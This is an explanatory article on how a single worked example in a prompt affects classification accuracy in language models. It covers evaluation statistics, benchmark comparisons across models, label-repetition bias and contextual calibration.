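# One-shot examples in prompts: when a single example helps or harms classification by language models

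## What a one-shot prompt contains and how its effect is measured

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. People use these models to classify texts, such as reviews by sentiment, news stories by topic, or customer messages by department. They write a prompt, which is the text the model continues, and take the label from the continuation. A one-shot prompt contains exactly one worked example, which is an input together with its correct answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, and a few-shot prompt contains several.

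Adding one example to a prompt often raises accuracy but sometimes lowers it. A common explanation for the drop is that the model, especially a small one, copies details of the example instead of applying the rule. This explanation is hard to test because a single example changes several things about a prompt at once, and chance alone easily produces small differences in accuracy.

The vocabulary comes largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. It defines one-shot prompting as giving the model a task description in ordinary language and one demonstration, and zero-shot prompting as giving the description alone. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. When examples in the prompt change the model's answers, the effect is called in-context learning. The term "one-shot" has since been used more loosely. *Supervision versus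 Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), for example, applies it to a prompt with one example for each of two classes. Such a "one per class" prompt shows the model every label, while a prompt with one example in total shows only one.

### One task, two prompts

Suppose a shop wants to sort customer messages into four categories. A zero-shot prompt might read:

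```
Sort the customer message into one category: refund, delivery,
account or other.
refund: the customer asks for money back.
delivery: the customer asks when or where a parcel will arrive.
account: the customer asks for help with a login or personal details.
other: the customer asks for anything else, or for nothing.
Go by what the customer asks for. Answer with the category name only.

Message: I can't log in since I changed my phone number. Please help.
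Category:
```

The one-shot prompt adds two lines:

```
Sort the customer message into one category: refund, delivery,
account or other.
refund: the customer asks for money back.
delivery: the customer asks when or where a parcel will arrive.
account: the customer asks for help with a login or personal details.
other: the customer asks for anything else, or for nothing.
Go by what the customer asks for. Answer with the category name only.
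```

Message: The kettle I ordered came a week late and the lid is cracked.
I want my money back.
Category: refund

Message: I can't log in since I changed my phone number. Please help.
Category:
```

The opening block is the instruction, which describes the task and lists the labels the model may use. The kettle message with its answer is the example. The login message is the query, the new input the model must classify.

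In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) write a one-example prompt as $I \oplus T(x_1, y_1) \oplus Q(x)$, which joins the instruction $I$, a template $T$ containing the example's input $x_1$ and label $y_1$, and the query $Q(x)$, in that order. If a researcher deletes only the middle term, the example is the only difference between the two prompts. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, but their prompts differ in more than the examples. Their zero-shot prompt opens with the instruction, while their prompt with examples puts the instruction after the examples and rewords it to refer back to them. The difference between the two scores therefore mixes the effect of the examples with the effect of the new wording. They also report that minor changes in phrasing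 had a small but measurable effect on results.

There are two usual ways to get a label out of the model. A researcher can let it write and then search the output for a category name. If the scoring program finds no valid name, that is a parse failure, and it normally counts as an error even if the model had the right category somewhere in its prose. Or the researcher can compare probabilities directly. Dikaios and colleagues take each label $y$, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces in which a model reads and writes), and choose the label with the highest sum:

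$$L(y \mid X) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $X$ is the prompt. Parse failures cannot occur under this method, so an example earns no credit for curing them.

The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it treats the shop's definitions as just the start of a document. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions, and a reasoning model has been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

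### What one example carries

The shop wants the model to pick up some of the information in the kettle example. The example shows the output format, one lower-case word after "Category:", and confirms that "refund" is one of the labels. It also helps define that label, since a late parcel still counts as "refund" when the customer wants money back. This illustrates the rule that the customer's request determines the category.

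The example also includes incidental features. The message is about a kettle, is eighteen words long, opens with a complaint, and happens to be labeled "refund". Nothing in the example marks these features as irrelevant. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends varying examples enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns, and using tags to separate them from the instructions. A one-shot prompt can use tags, but a single example cannot provide variety.

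In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested which features of the examples models use. They considered four: the pairing of inputs with correct labels, the kind of text the inputs come from, the set of labels, and the format. They put 16 examples in the prompt and corrupted one feature at a time. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly, and replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings they tried. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides the benefit of examples differently and reaches a compatible result. Most of the gain came from steering models towards the right label words and format, while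 the ability to tell classes apart was the least stable component.

Both studies used models that are now old, and Min and colleagues used many examples, so neither settles what one example does today. They do suggest why one example might help little. The shop's instruction already lists the labels and prescribes the format. If examples mainly supply these, the kettle message adds little, but its accidental features are still in the prompt.

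### Telling rule use from copying

A customer might write, "The kettle I ordered came a week late and the lid is cracked. When will the new lid arrive?" The customer is asking about a parcel, so the correct label under the rule is "delivery". A model that copies the label of the most similar text in its prompt answers "refund". This is a copying error, a wrong answer that reproduces the label, or some other detail, of an example in the prompt. Rule use means answering by the rule that defines the task, even when a query looks unlike the example. For instance, "You charged me twice for headphones, please return one payment" is a refund request, although it doesn't mention a kettle. A model that merely repeats "refund" would also label this query correctly, so the query can't distinguish repetition from rule use.

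One wrong "refund" on the lid query is weak evidence that the example caused the error. The model might give that answer with no example at all, since cracked goods and refunds often appear together in ordinary text. If it answers "delivery" under the zero-shot prompt and "refund" under the one-shot prompt, the example is the likely cause, but the resemblance between the two messages may not be. The model could have a label bias, a tendency to give one label too often whatever the query. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 frequently repeated the class of its single example. Queries such as the login message help separate the two explanations, because resemblance is unlikely to cause a wrong "refund" on a text that shares nothing with the example.

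Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one of their prompts, every example is either a positive film review or a negative restaurant review, so two rules, sentiment and topic, fit the labels equally well. The test queries are texts to which the two rules assign different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. For each rule, the researchers compute the share of the model's answers that match it. The two shares add up to 1 because each answer matches exactly one rule, and a share of 0.5 means that the model favours neither.

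### Stated and hidden rules

The shop's prompt states the rule in its instruction, so the example is partly redundant. A small change to the prompt hides the rule.

```
Give the message a code: 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Message: The kettle I ordered came a week late and the lid is cracked.
I want my money back.
Code: 1

Message: The kettle I ordered came a week late and the lid is cracked.
When will the new lid arrive?
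Code:
```

The example is now the only evidence of the rule, and it is poor evidence because code 1 could stand for refund requests, complaints, or kettles. Answering "1" again fits everything in the prompt, so it is hard to call that answer a failure of reasoning, and reasoning could not reveal what codes 2 to 4 mean. When the prompt states the rule, the model has the information it needs to classify the message, and if it wrongly copies the example's code, it has failed to use that information. Results from hidden-rule experiments therefore do not apply to prompts like the shop's without further argument.

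Label names such as "refund" reveal much of the rule even without definitions, which is why Si and colleagues used the labels 0 and 1 in their basic set-up. The choice of examples also matters when the rule is hidden. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) compares examples that make the task clear with examples that leave it ambiguous, giving two Qwen models two, four or eight examples. The clear examples led to higher accuracy in every comparison.

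Stating a rule does not guarantee that a model follows it. When Si and colleagues added an instruction naming the less conventional of two rules, the share of answers that followed it rose from 30.5% to 54.7% in an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 but fell from 46.9% to 44.5% in the base version. In *Watch and Learn* (2026), a study of models that handle images, training on examples whose rule was not stated raised scores by 17 and 22 points in two comparisons. The same training with the rule written into the prompt raised scores by only about 12 points in each, and the resulting model was less sensitive to shuffled answers in the examples, which suggests that it relied on them less.

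### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of queries with a correct answer. It can be high even when a model gets every query in a rare class wrong. For example, if a test set has 40 refund, 30 delivery, 20 account and 10 "other" messages, a model that labels the first three groups correctly but labels every "other" message "refund" has an accuracy of 90%.

Macro F1 exposes the problem. For each class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's $c$ answers that are right, and recall $R_c$ is the share of true $c$ messages that the model finds. The class score is

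$$F1_c = \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example "refund" has a precision of 40/50 and a recall of 1, hence a score of 0.89. "Delivery" and "account" score 1, "other" scores 0, and macro F1 is 0.72. The measure suits one-shot experiments because an example that pulls answers towards its own label may do most of its damage in the small classes.

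### The same queries for both prompts

Suppose a model classifies 160 of 200 messages correctly with the zero-shot prompt and 150 of 200 with the one-shot prompt, so accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Before attributing the drop to the example, we need to know whether both prompts were tested on the same messages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. If one student takes this year's exam and another takes last year's, the higher mark may reflect easier questions. The same gap means more when both students take the same exam.

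Using the same queries also calls for a different calculation. As Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain, two scores on the same items are not independent, so a researcher cannot simply add their separate variances. The right starting point is a table of what happened to each query:

| | One-shot right | One-shot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot right | 140 | 20 |
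| Zero-shot wrong | 10 | 30 |

The 170 messages on which both prompts succeed or both fail contain no information about which prompt is better. What matters is the other 30, of which the example corrected 10 and spoiled 20. McNemar's test, which the statistician McNemar published in 1947, treats these 30 as coin tosses. If the example had no overall effect on accuracy, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 20, in either direction:

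$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{10} \binom{30}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.10.$$

Chance alone would produce such a split about one time in ten, so the fall is not statistically significant at the customary 5% threshold. With 1,000 messages, 50 answers corrected and 100 spoiled, the fall is again 5 points, but the p-value is about 0.00005. The p-value also depends on how many answers changed. If the example had spoiled 10 of the 200 answers and corrected none, accuracy would also have dropped by 5 points, but the p-value would have been 0.002.

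Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, which suits their question of whether a compressed model has become worse. An example can help or harm, so the two-sided version is appropriate here, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) applies it to a Yiddish language model. The choice matters because a one-sided test of 10 against 20 gives a p-value of 0.049, which is below the threshold. For larger counts, an approximation is enough. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, switches to one at 25 changed answers, and it also gives about 0.10 for the 30 in the table.

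A p-value of 0.10 does not show that the example was harmless, because a test on 200 queries can miss a real effect. Dwivedi and Soni, who used 200, estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 to 0.05 in macro F1 with 80% probability would take about 700. Macro F1 is not an average over single queries, so McNemar's test does not apply to it, but a permutation test does. This test swaps the two prompts' predictions on randomly chosen queries and recomputes the gap in macro F1. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

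Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the added example. Kübler and colleagues point out that rounding errors can alter a model's output between runs even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. Running the zero-shot prompt twice shows roughly how many of the 30 changes to expect from rounding errors.

### Other examples, other labels

However small the p-value and however many queries are tested, the result applies only to the example that was in the prompt. The kettle message shows one label and one topic, and a password message labelled "account" might have had the opposite effect.

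Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured how much results can depend on the choice of example. One model answered questions about videos and a second model judged the answers. On one benchmark, the share of accepted answers was 55.1% with no example and between 53.1% and 71.2% with each of five different single examples. Testing only the first example would have shown a gain of 16.1 points, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.126). Each example appeared in the prompts of both models, so results may well vary less in plain classification.

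The remedy is to vary the examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* draws them at random for each query, which averages over their peculiarities but does not show which ones helped. Dikaios and colleagues made ten random draws, tested every prompt on the same remaining queries, and split the one-shot results by the example's label. In four of their five models, the label made a statistically significant difference on at least one dataset. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples, so their one-shot scores combine the effect of having an example with the effect of the particular example used.

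With five examples of each label, the shop would make 20 one-shot runs on the same 200 messages and compare each run with the same zero-shot answers. The average of the 20 differences estimates the general effect of adding an example, and their spread shows how much the effect depends on which example is used. Pooling all 4,000 one-shot answers in a single McNemar table would make the p-value far too small, because the same 200 messages recur in every run.

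## Benchmark comparisons of prompts with no example and with one

Published comparisons seldom test many single examples on the same queries. Most report one score without an example and one with whichever example the researchers happened to draw. They can still show how large the changes get and in which models. In the most detailed comparison, Dwivedi and Soni reported in July 2026 that one example greatly improved the results of a model with eight billion weights and worsened those of two much larger models.

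### Five models and 200 news articles

Dwivedi and Soni tested every model and prompt on the same 200 items from the test portion of AG News, a standard collection of short news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Their instruction lists the classes and asks for the category name only. It doesn't define the classes, so it includes less of the rule than the shop's prompt does. A report on a technology company's earnings, for instance, could reasonably go under Business or Science/Technology. The models always generated the most likely next token, up to a limit of 20 tokens.

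Three of the five models belong to the Llama family, which Meta releases for others to run. The "8B" and "70B" in two of their names give the number of weights in billions. Llama 4 Scout is a mixture of experts, in which a routing component sends each token through only part of the network, so the model uses about 17 billion of its 109 billion weights for each token. Google and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of the other two models, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, but sell them as light, cheap versions of larger models.

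The macro F1 scores, by number of examples in the prompt, were:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |

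Three of the five models scored lower with one example than with none. GPT-4o-mini fell by 0.020, Llama 3.3 70B by 0.150 and Llama 4 Scout by 0.182. Gemini Flash Lite rose by 0.011, and Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of the five known to be small, rose by 0.340.

### Which changes exceed sampling error

Dwivedi and Soni computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 200 articles at random from the 200, allowing repeats, recomputed the score, and did this 10,000 times. They report a one-example interval only for Scout. It runs from 0.633 to 0.754, well below the zero-shot interval of 0.829 to 0.921, so chance in the selection of articles can't explain the fall.

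The permutation tests compare zero examples with two, five or eight, but not with one. The results at those higher counts still leave little doubt that the other two large changes at one example were real. The 8B model's score rose by 0.341 with two examples (p < 0.0001) and by almost the same amount with one. The 70B model's score fell by 0.122 with five examples (p < 0.0001) and by more with one.

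The changes in the two commercial models are too small to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's fall of 0.020 on 200 articles amounts to about four answers, and Gemini's rise to about two. Even if the example had made exactly four of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers wrong and corrected none, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the single example shifted GPT-4o-mini slightly in the wrong direction, but the fall may be due to chance. The finding that three of five models lost is therefore weaker than it sounds, since two lost, one gained, and two showed no detectable change.

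The effect sizes in Dwivedi and Soni's paper are unreliable. For the difference between Gemini's best score and its zero-shot score, they report a p-value of 0.23 and a Cohen's d of 1.70, meaning that the two averages lie 1.70 standard deviations apart. With 200 articles per prompt, those two numbers can't both be right, because a difference that large would give a p-value close to zero. Their values for d, which go up to 10.98 for the 8B model, are roughly what one gets by dividing the difference by the uncertainty of the average score instead of the spread between individual articles.

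### The scoring program

The harm to the 70B model looked much worse at first because Dwivedi and Soni's first scoring program found no label in up to 76% of the model's outputs. They wrote a second program that picks out class names by pattern, which almost eliminated these failures.

| Examples | Parse failures, first program | Parse failures, corrected | Macro F1, first program | Macro F1, corrected |
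|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 2% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 2% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

One example appeared to lower the model's score by 0.254 under the first scoring program, but lowered it by only 0.150 under the corrected one. With five examples, the apparent drop of 0.540 shrank to 0.122, so more than three quarters of the original drop came from the scoring.

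The share of outputs that the first program couldn't read doubled when Dwivedi and Soni added the example, even though it showed a bare category name after "Category:", as the instruction asks. If an example mainly helps a model follow the required format, this one seems to have had the opposite effect on the 70B model.

The cause of the failures in the first column is uncertain, but they probably come from a stricter version of the first program than the one Dwivedi and Soni print, perhaps one that required the output to be the label and nothing else. They quote a typical failure, a sentence that describes the article and ends by classifying it as World, and they blame the colon and formatting marks before the label. But the printed program looks for a label anywhere in the output, ignoring case, so it would have found "World" there. It would also find World, Sports or Business in any output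 where the corrected program finds them. Another problem with the quoted sentence is that it runs past 20 tokens before it reaches the label.

A loss remains after the correction. The new program found a label in all 200 one-shot outputs, but the label was wrong more often than without an example. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model was misclassifying articles. This may be partly right, but the corrected program takes the first class name in the output as the answer. If an output begins "This article about the world oil market", the program records World, even if the model would have gone on to choose Business. The 20-token limit also cuts off long answers before the model states its choice. The remaining loss is about 30 articles, and the first program had failed on 80 outputs. If most of those 80 were wordy answers, misreadings among them could account for much of the loss, but confirming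 this would require the raw outputs.

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) offers weak evidence that the loss in this model is real. Of the ten models that produced valid answers on Ukrainian news, only a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored lower when given several examples, and its 2.5-point drop was not statistically significant. Parse failures don't explain every loss. In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, three examples lowered the scores of most general-purpose models. Invalid outputs from Qwen2.5-72B rose to 10.8%, but the Llama models' scores also fell, even though Llama 3.1 70B produced no invalid outputs.

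Dwivedi and Soni believe that Llama 3.1 8B could already classify the articles and needed the example only to see the format. They give no parse-failure rate for this model, which leaves their explanation in doubt. If many of its zero-shot outputs contained no usable label, the example corrected the format, and a comparison of label probabilities might have shown little or no gain. If the outputs were readable but wrong, the example gave the model information about the classes.

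The 8B model's fall back to 0.553 with eight examples on AG News is also hard to explain. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed its context capacity, but Llama 3.1 can take in about 128,000 tokens, and eight short news items fill a tiny fraction of that. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports no such drop on average. Across eight classification tasks, the same model's accuracy rose from 69.5% with no examples to 79.3% with eight. Those figures exclude outputs that matched no label, so the rise doesn't come from fewer parse failures. The drop on AG News therefore isn't due to a general limit of the model.

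### Four regimes for five models

Dwivedi and Soni sort their models into four regimes based on two properties, the strength of a model's prior (the expectations about the task it brings from training) and how easily examples disrupt the model. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are "calibrated performers", which do well without examples and change little with them. Llama 3.1 8B is a "format-dependent learner", Scout is a "zero-shot specialist", and Llama 3.3 70B is a "prior-dominated learner" whose score falls and then partly recovers.

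The scheme sorts five models into four regimes, so it would fit almost any results. Comparing its two properties with the scores is a fairer test, and they don't match for Scout. The scheme assigns Scout a weak prior and GPT-4o-mini a strong one, although Scout scored higher with no examples (0.877 against 0.845). The practical advice is also inconsistent. Dwivedi and Soni tell users to avoid examples if a model scores above 0.85 without them, but Gemini scored 0.886 without them and did best with two. A few lines earlier, they recommend two or three examples for Gemini.

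The researchers suggest that Scout's scores vary because different sets of examples send tokens through different experts. They cite an alternating pattern, with better scores at zero and two examples than at one and three, but the pattern breaks at eight, where the score is the same as at one. For the 70B model, they propose that one or two examples lead it to reason about the examples themselves, which lengthens its answers, and that more examples move it back towards short labels. They did not measure Scout's routing or the 70B model's attention, which they leave to future work. Both explanations could be true, but they are guesses made after seeing the scores.

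The choice of examples could also explain both curves. The examples came from a fixed pool, apparently with a separate selection for each number of examples, so the two-example prompt may not include the article used in the one-example prompt. Scout's rise from 0.695 to 0.820 and fall to 0.704 could then reflect better and worse selections. Dwivedi and Soni partly accept this explanation, remarking that Scout seems more sensitive to particular configurations of examples than to their number. They also list the fixed examples and the single dataset among their limitations.

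The fixed examples matter even more for the one-shot column. All five models apparently saw the same article, so the column shows only that article's effect. A different article might have lowered Gemini's performance instead of Scout's.

Dwivedi and Soni don't report which of the four labels that article had. They average their scores for each class over all six example counts, so readers can't check whether Scout chose the example's label in the extra errors it made with one example. If the example was a Sports article and Scout began labeling Business articles as Sports, label repetition would be the likely cause. Without that information, the two largest losses are not evidence for or against label repetition.

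### One example in Maltese

*MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) compared prompts with one example and with none in far more models. It tested 55 openly available models, with between 300 million and 15 billion weights, on tasks in Maltese. Many of these models had no documented training on Maltese. The one-shot prompt put a solved item, in the same template, before the query. For classification tasks with a single correct label, Micallef and Borg compared the probabilities of the possible labels, as Dikaios and colleagues did, so the example could not improve scores by preventing parse failures.

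One example helped on average with every kind of text generation that Micallef and Borg tried: translation into Maltese, headlines, summaries, and sentences written from structured data. The improvement was negligible, however, for summaries of European Union legal documents. In classification, instruction-tuned models gained clearly on sentiment and on one set of news topics, but average scores fell slightly on three other tasks, which asked for the topics of Bible verses, news articles and EU legal documents. The Bible set has only 111 test items, so a slight fall there means little. Micallef and Borg think the inputs for the legal documents were so long that the software had to truncate them, which would weaken any effect of an example.

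Generation probably benefited more because a model that has to write Maltese can use a sample of the language, while a model that only has to rank a few fixed labels gains much less from seeing a sample answer. Translating the instruction into Maltese didn't serve the same purpose, and scores generally got worse when Micallef and Borg tried it.

These averages overstate the benefit because they exclude two model families, mT0 and BLOOMZ, that did worse with one example. Micallef and Borg attribute this to the families' instruction training, which used prompts without examples. The two families come in nine sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion weights. Without an example, the largest mT0 ranked second of all the models over the whole benchmark. If Micallef and Borg are right about the cause, a model's training can matter more than its size in determining whether an example hurts.

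### Two models that gained

Alhazmi and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected*, used a reading test. The model receives a news article and a one-line summary with a word missing, and chooses the missing word from five abstract candidates, such as "security" or "objectives", by answering with a digit from 0 to 4. They first tested a range of models without examples, then tested the best open model and the best closed model with one example and with two.

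| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy of Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.76% | 65.83% |
| One | 70.25% | 71.45% |
| Two | 73.60% | 72.28% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 837 questions, on which Gemma, an open model from Google, gave 46 more correct answers with one example than with none, and GPT-4o-mini gave 47 more. Alhazmi and Jiang report no significance tests. Even a test that ignores the pairing of the questions, and is therefore normally conservative, gives p-values between 0.01 and 0.02 for the two gains, so both probably exceed sampling error. The system prompt that Alhazmi and Jiang print includes a sentence telling the model that it will be given some examples. If they left that sentence in the zero-shot prompt, it may have lowered the baseline scores and inflated the gains.

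With one example, GPT-4o-mini gained 5.6 points on the multiple-choice reading test but showed no detectable change on AG News. "Business" means the same thing in every AG News query, so a bias towards the example's label produces the same kind of error throughout the test. In the reading test, the digit 3 stands for a different word in each question, so a model could still favour the digit it saw in the example but couldn't carry over a category. The gain therefore shows that one example can help a model answer multiple-choice reading questions, but it is weaker evidence about sorting texts into fixed classes.

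Alhazmi and Jiang also didn't give examples to the weaker models, which are the ones the common explanation is about. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 52.45% without any examples.

### How many models gain and how many lose

Dwivedi and Soni and Alhazmi and Jiang together give seven pairs of scores for a named model with no example and with exactly one. Four went up and three went down. Without the two changes that chance could easily produce, three gains and two losses remain:

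| Model | Task | Change with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News topics | +0.340 macro F1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Missing word | +5.6 points accuracy |
| Gemma-2-9B | Missing word | +5.5 points accuracy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | News topics | −0.150 macro F1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | News topics | −0.182 macro F1 |

The table does not suggest that a single example harms small models in particular. Two of the gains belong to models with fewer than ten billion weights, and both losses belong to much larger ones. But five results are weak evidence that larger models are the ones harmed, and both losses come from one article in one prompt. Llama 3.1 8B also started from a very low score, so it had the most room to improve and the least to lose.

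*Decoding high-order clinical correlations*, a medical study, found a similar pattern but doesn't give exact scores. GPT-3.5 did better on a medical test with one example than with none. The strongest system in the study, an agent built on GPT-4, scored lowest with one example and highest with five.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a task with two options, giving them zero, one, five or ten examples. The model reads an unfinished phrase such as "She deposited money at the", then a hint, and picks the sense of the next word that fits the hint. Accuracy improved with examples in Qwen-14B, LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B, three of the larger models, and stayed level or fell in several others. The test had only 20 distinct items, each shown five times, so each item accounts for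 five percentage points of accuracy.

Two of the small models in that study, Qwen-0.5B and LLaMA-3B, scored 48% however many examples they saw, which is exactly the score a model would get by always answering A. A model that does this isn't classifying the inputs, so an example can't make its classification worse. It also isn't copying the example, because it scores the same when the prompt contains none. With only the one-shot results, this behaviour could easily be mistaken for copying.

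The count excludes several other comparisons because they use more than one example. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) tested five Llama models, from 1B to 70B parameters, with one example for each of three classes and found no improvement over zero-shot prompts in most cases. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 showed opposite label biases when given one example per class.

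As of early December 2026, no published comparison of exactly one example with none appears to cover models released in the second half of the year. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, is the newest of the five models in the table. No benchmark in computer science or biomedical journals appears to show losses in most models and trace those in the small models to copying. Dwivedi and Soni come closest, with losses in three of five models, but their small model gained and they didn't test for copying.

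## How one example shifts the choice of label

A single example can lower accuracy by making a model choose that example's label too often, even if the model distinguishes the queries as well as it did without the example. Zhao and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2021, after testing GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3. Those base models are outdated, but later work still builds on the three biases described in the paper and on its method of correcting for them.

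### Three biases in GPT-3

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give the label that appears most often among the examples, and recency bias is its tendency to give the label nearest the end of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the smallest GPT-3 they tested with three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of a balanced set of queries, so recency outweighed a three-to-one majority. With a single example, the two biases are indistinguishable because its label is both the most frequent and the most recent.

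Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict labels that are common words in its training text, and it can occur even without an example in the prompt. DBPedia, a collection of short encyclopedia-style descriptions, has 14 topic classes of equal size, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Newer models are also biased towards some label words, but word frequency doesn't predict this bias well. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with eight or nine billion weights. They looked for collapse, where a model gives one label to at least 80% of queries and scores near chance. When one word of a pair was much more common than the other, the model collapsed towards it in only 7 of 14 cases. The model's bias with no examples in the prompt was a better predictor, matching the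 direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of one example on six classification tasks. The one-example scores below are percent accuracies, averaged over five random choices of the example.

| Task | Classes | GPT-3 2.7B, none | GPT-3 2.7B, one | GPT-3 175B, none | GPT-3 175B, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 44.7 | 33.0 | 43.9 | 62.1 |
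| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 31.0 | 24.3 | 47.4 | 57.7 |
| Entailment (CB) | 3 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 30.4 | 50.9 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 2 | 44.8 | 49.6 | 57.8 | 62.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 93.3 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 22.0 | 79.3 |

The GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights lost accuracy on four of the six tasks, while the one with 175 billion gained on all six. (The paper's text lists film reviews among the four losses, but its results show a gain on film reviews and a loss on CB.) GPT-2 fits this pattern less well. It was smaller still, with 1.5 billion weights, but lost accuracy on only two tasks, although its fall on DBPedia, from 64.3% to 33.6%, was the largest of all.

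Zhao and colleagues attribute these losses to the model repeating the example's label. Parse failures can't explain the losses, because the researchers compared label probabilities. They don't report how often the small model repeated the label in one-shot prompts. The nearest figure comes from a fact-recall test with four examples, in which 50.2% of the small model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

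### How much repetition a loss implies

A simple model gives an idea of how much repetition it would take. Suppose a language model has accuracy $a$ without an example. Once the prompt contains one, the model gives the example's label to a random share $r$ of the queries, whatever they say, and answers the rest as before. If there are $K$ equally large classes, the repeated label is correct for $1/K$ of the queries that receive it. The new accuracy is

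$$a_1 = (1 - r)\,a + \frac{r}{K},$$

so the loss is $r(a - 1/K)$. With $a = 0.85$, $K = 4$ and $r = 0.2$, accuracy falls to $0.68 + 0.05 = 0.73$.

The same amount of label repetition reduces accuracy more in a model that was more accurate to begin with. On the same four classes, the model that starts at 0.85 loses 12 points, while one that starts at 0.45 loses only 4. A strong model can therefore lose more than a weak one without being more prone to repeat a label, which complicates comparisons between model sizes.

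For the small GPT-3 on DBPedia, the formula gives

$$r = \frac{0.360 - 0.259}{0.360 - 1/14} \approx 0.35.$$

If the model's other answers were spread evenly over the classes, about 40% of all its answers would have given the example's label, when only 7% should have. If repetition also caused all of Llama 4 Scout's loss on AG News, $r$ was about 0.3 there, and nearly half of Scout's answers gave the example's label, when only a quarter should have.

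The formula rests on three assumptions. First, it assumes that the classes are equally large, which is true of DBPedia but not of the shop's messages. If 40% of those messages are refund requests, repeating "refund" is right 40% of the time and lowers accuracy less than it would with equal classes. Second, it assumes that repetition is equally likely on every query. A bias would more plausibly change the model's answers where it was undecided, and it would have got many of those wrong anyway, so the same loss would require more repetition. Third, it assumes that the example does nothing useful. If the example also improves the remaining answers, a net loss requires still more repetition. The figure of 0.35 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate, provided that repetition caused the harm.

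### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases usually shift all the model's label probabilities in the same direction. With one of their film-review prompts, the small GPT-3 answered "Positive" too often at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have made it right 94% of the time, because its probabilities still separated most positive reviews from negative ones.

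Contextual calibration estimates a better cut-off without any labelled data:

1. Keep the instruction and the examples, but replace the query with a text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Read off the probability of each label and scale these so that they add up to 1. With no bias, they would all be equal.
3. For each real query, divide the probability of each label by the probability from step 2.
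4. Choose the label with the largest result.

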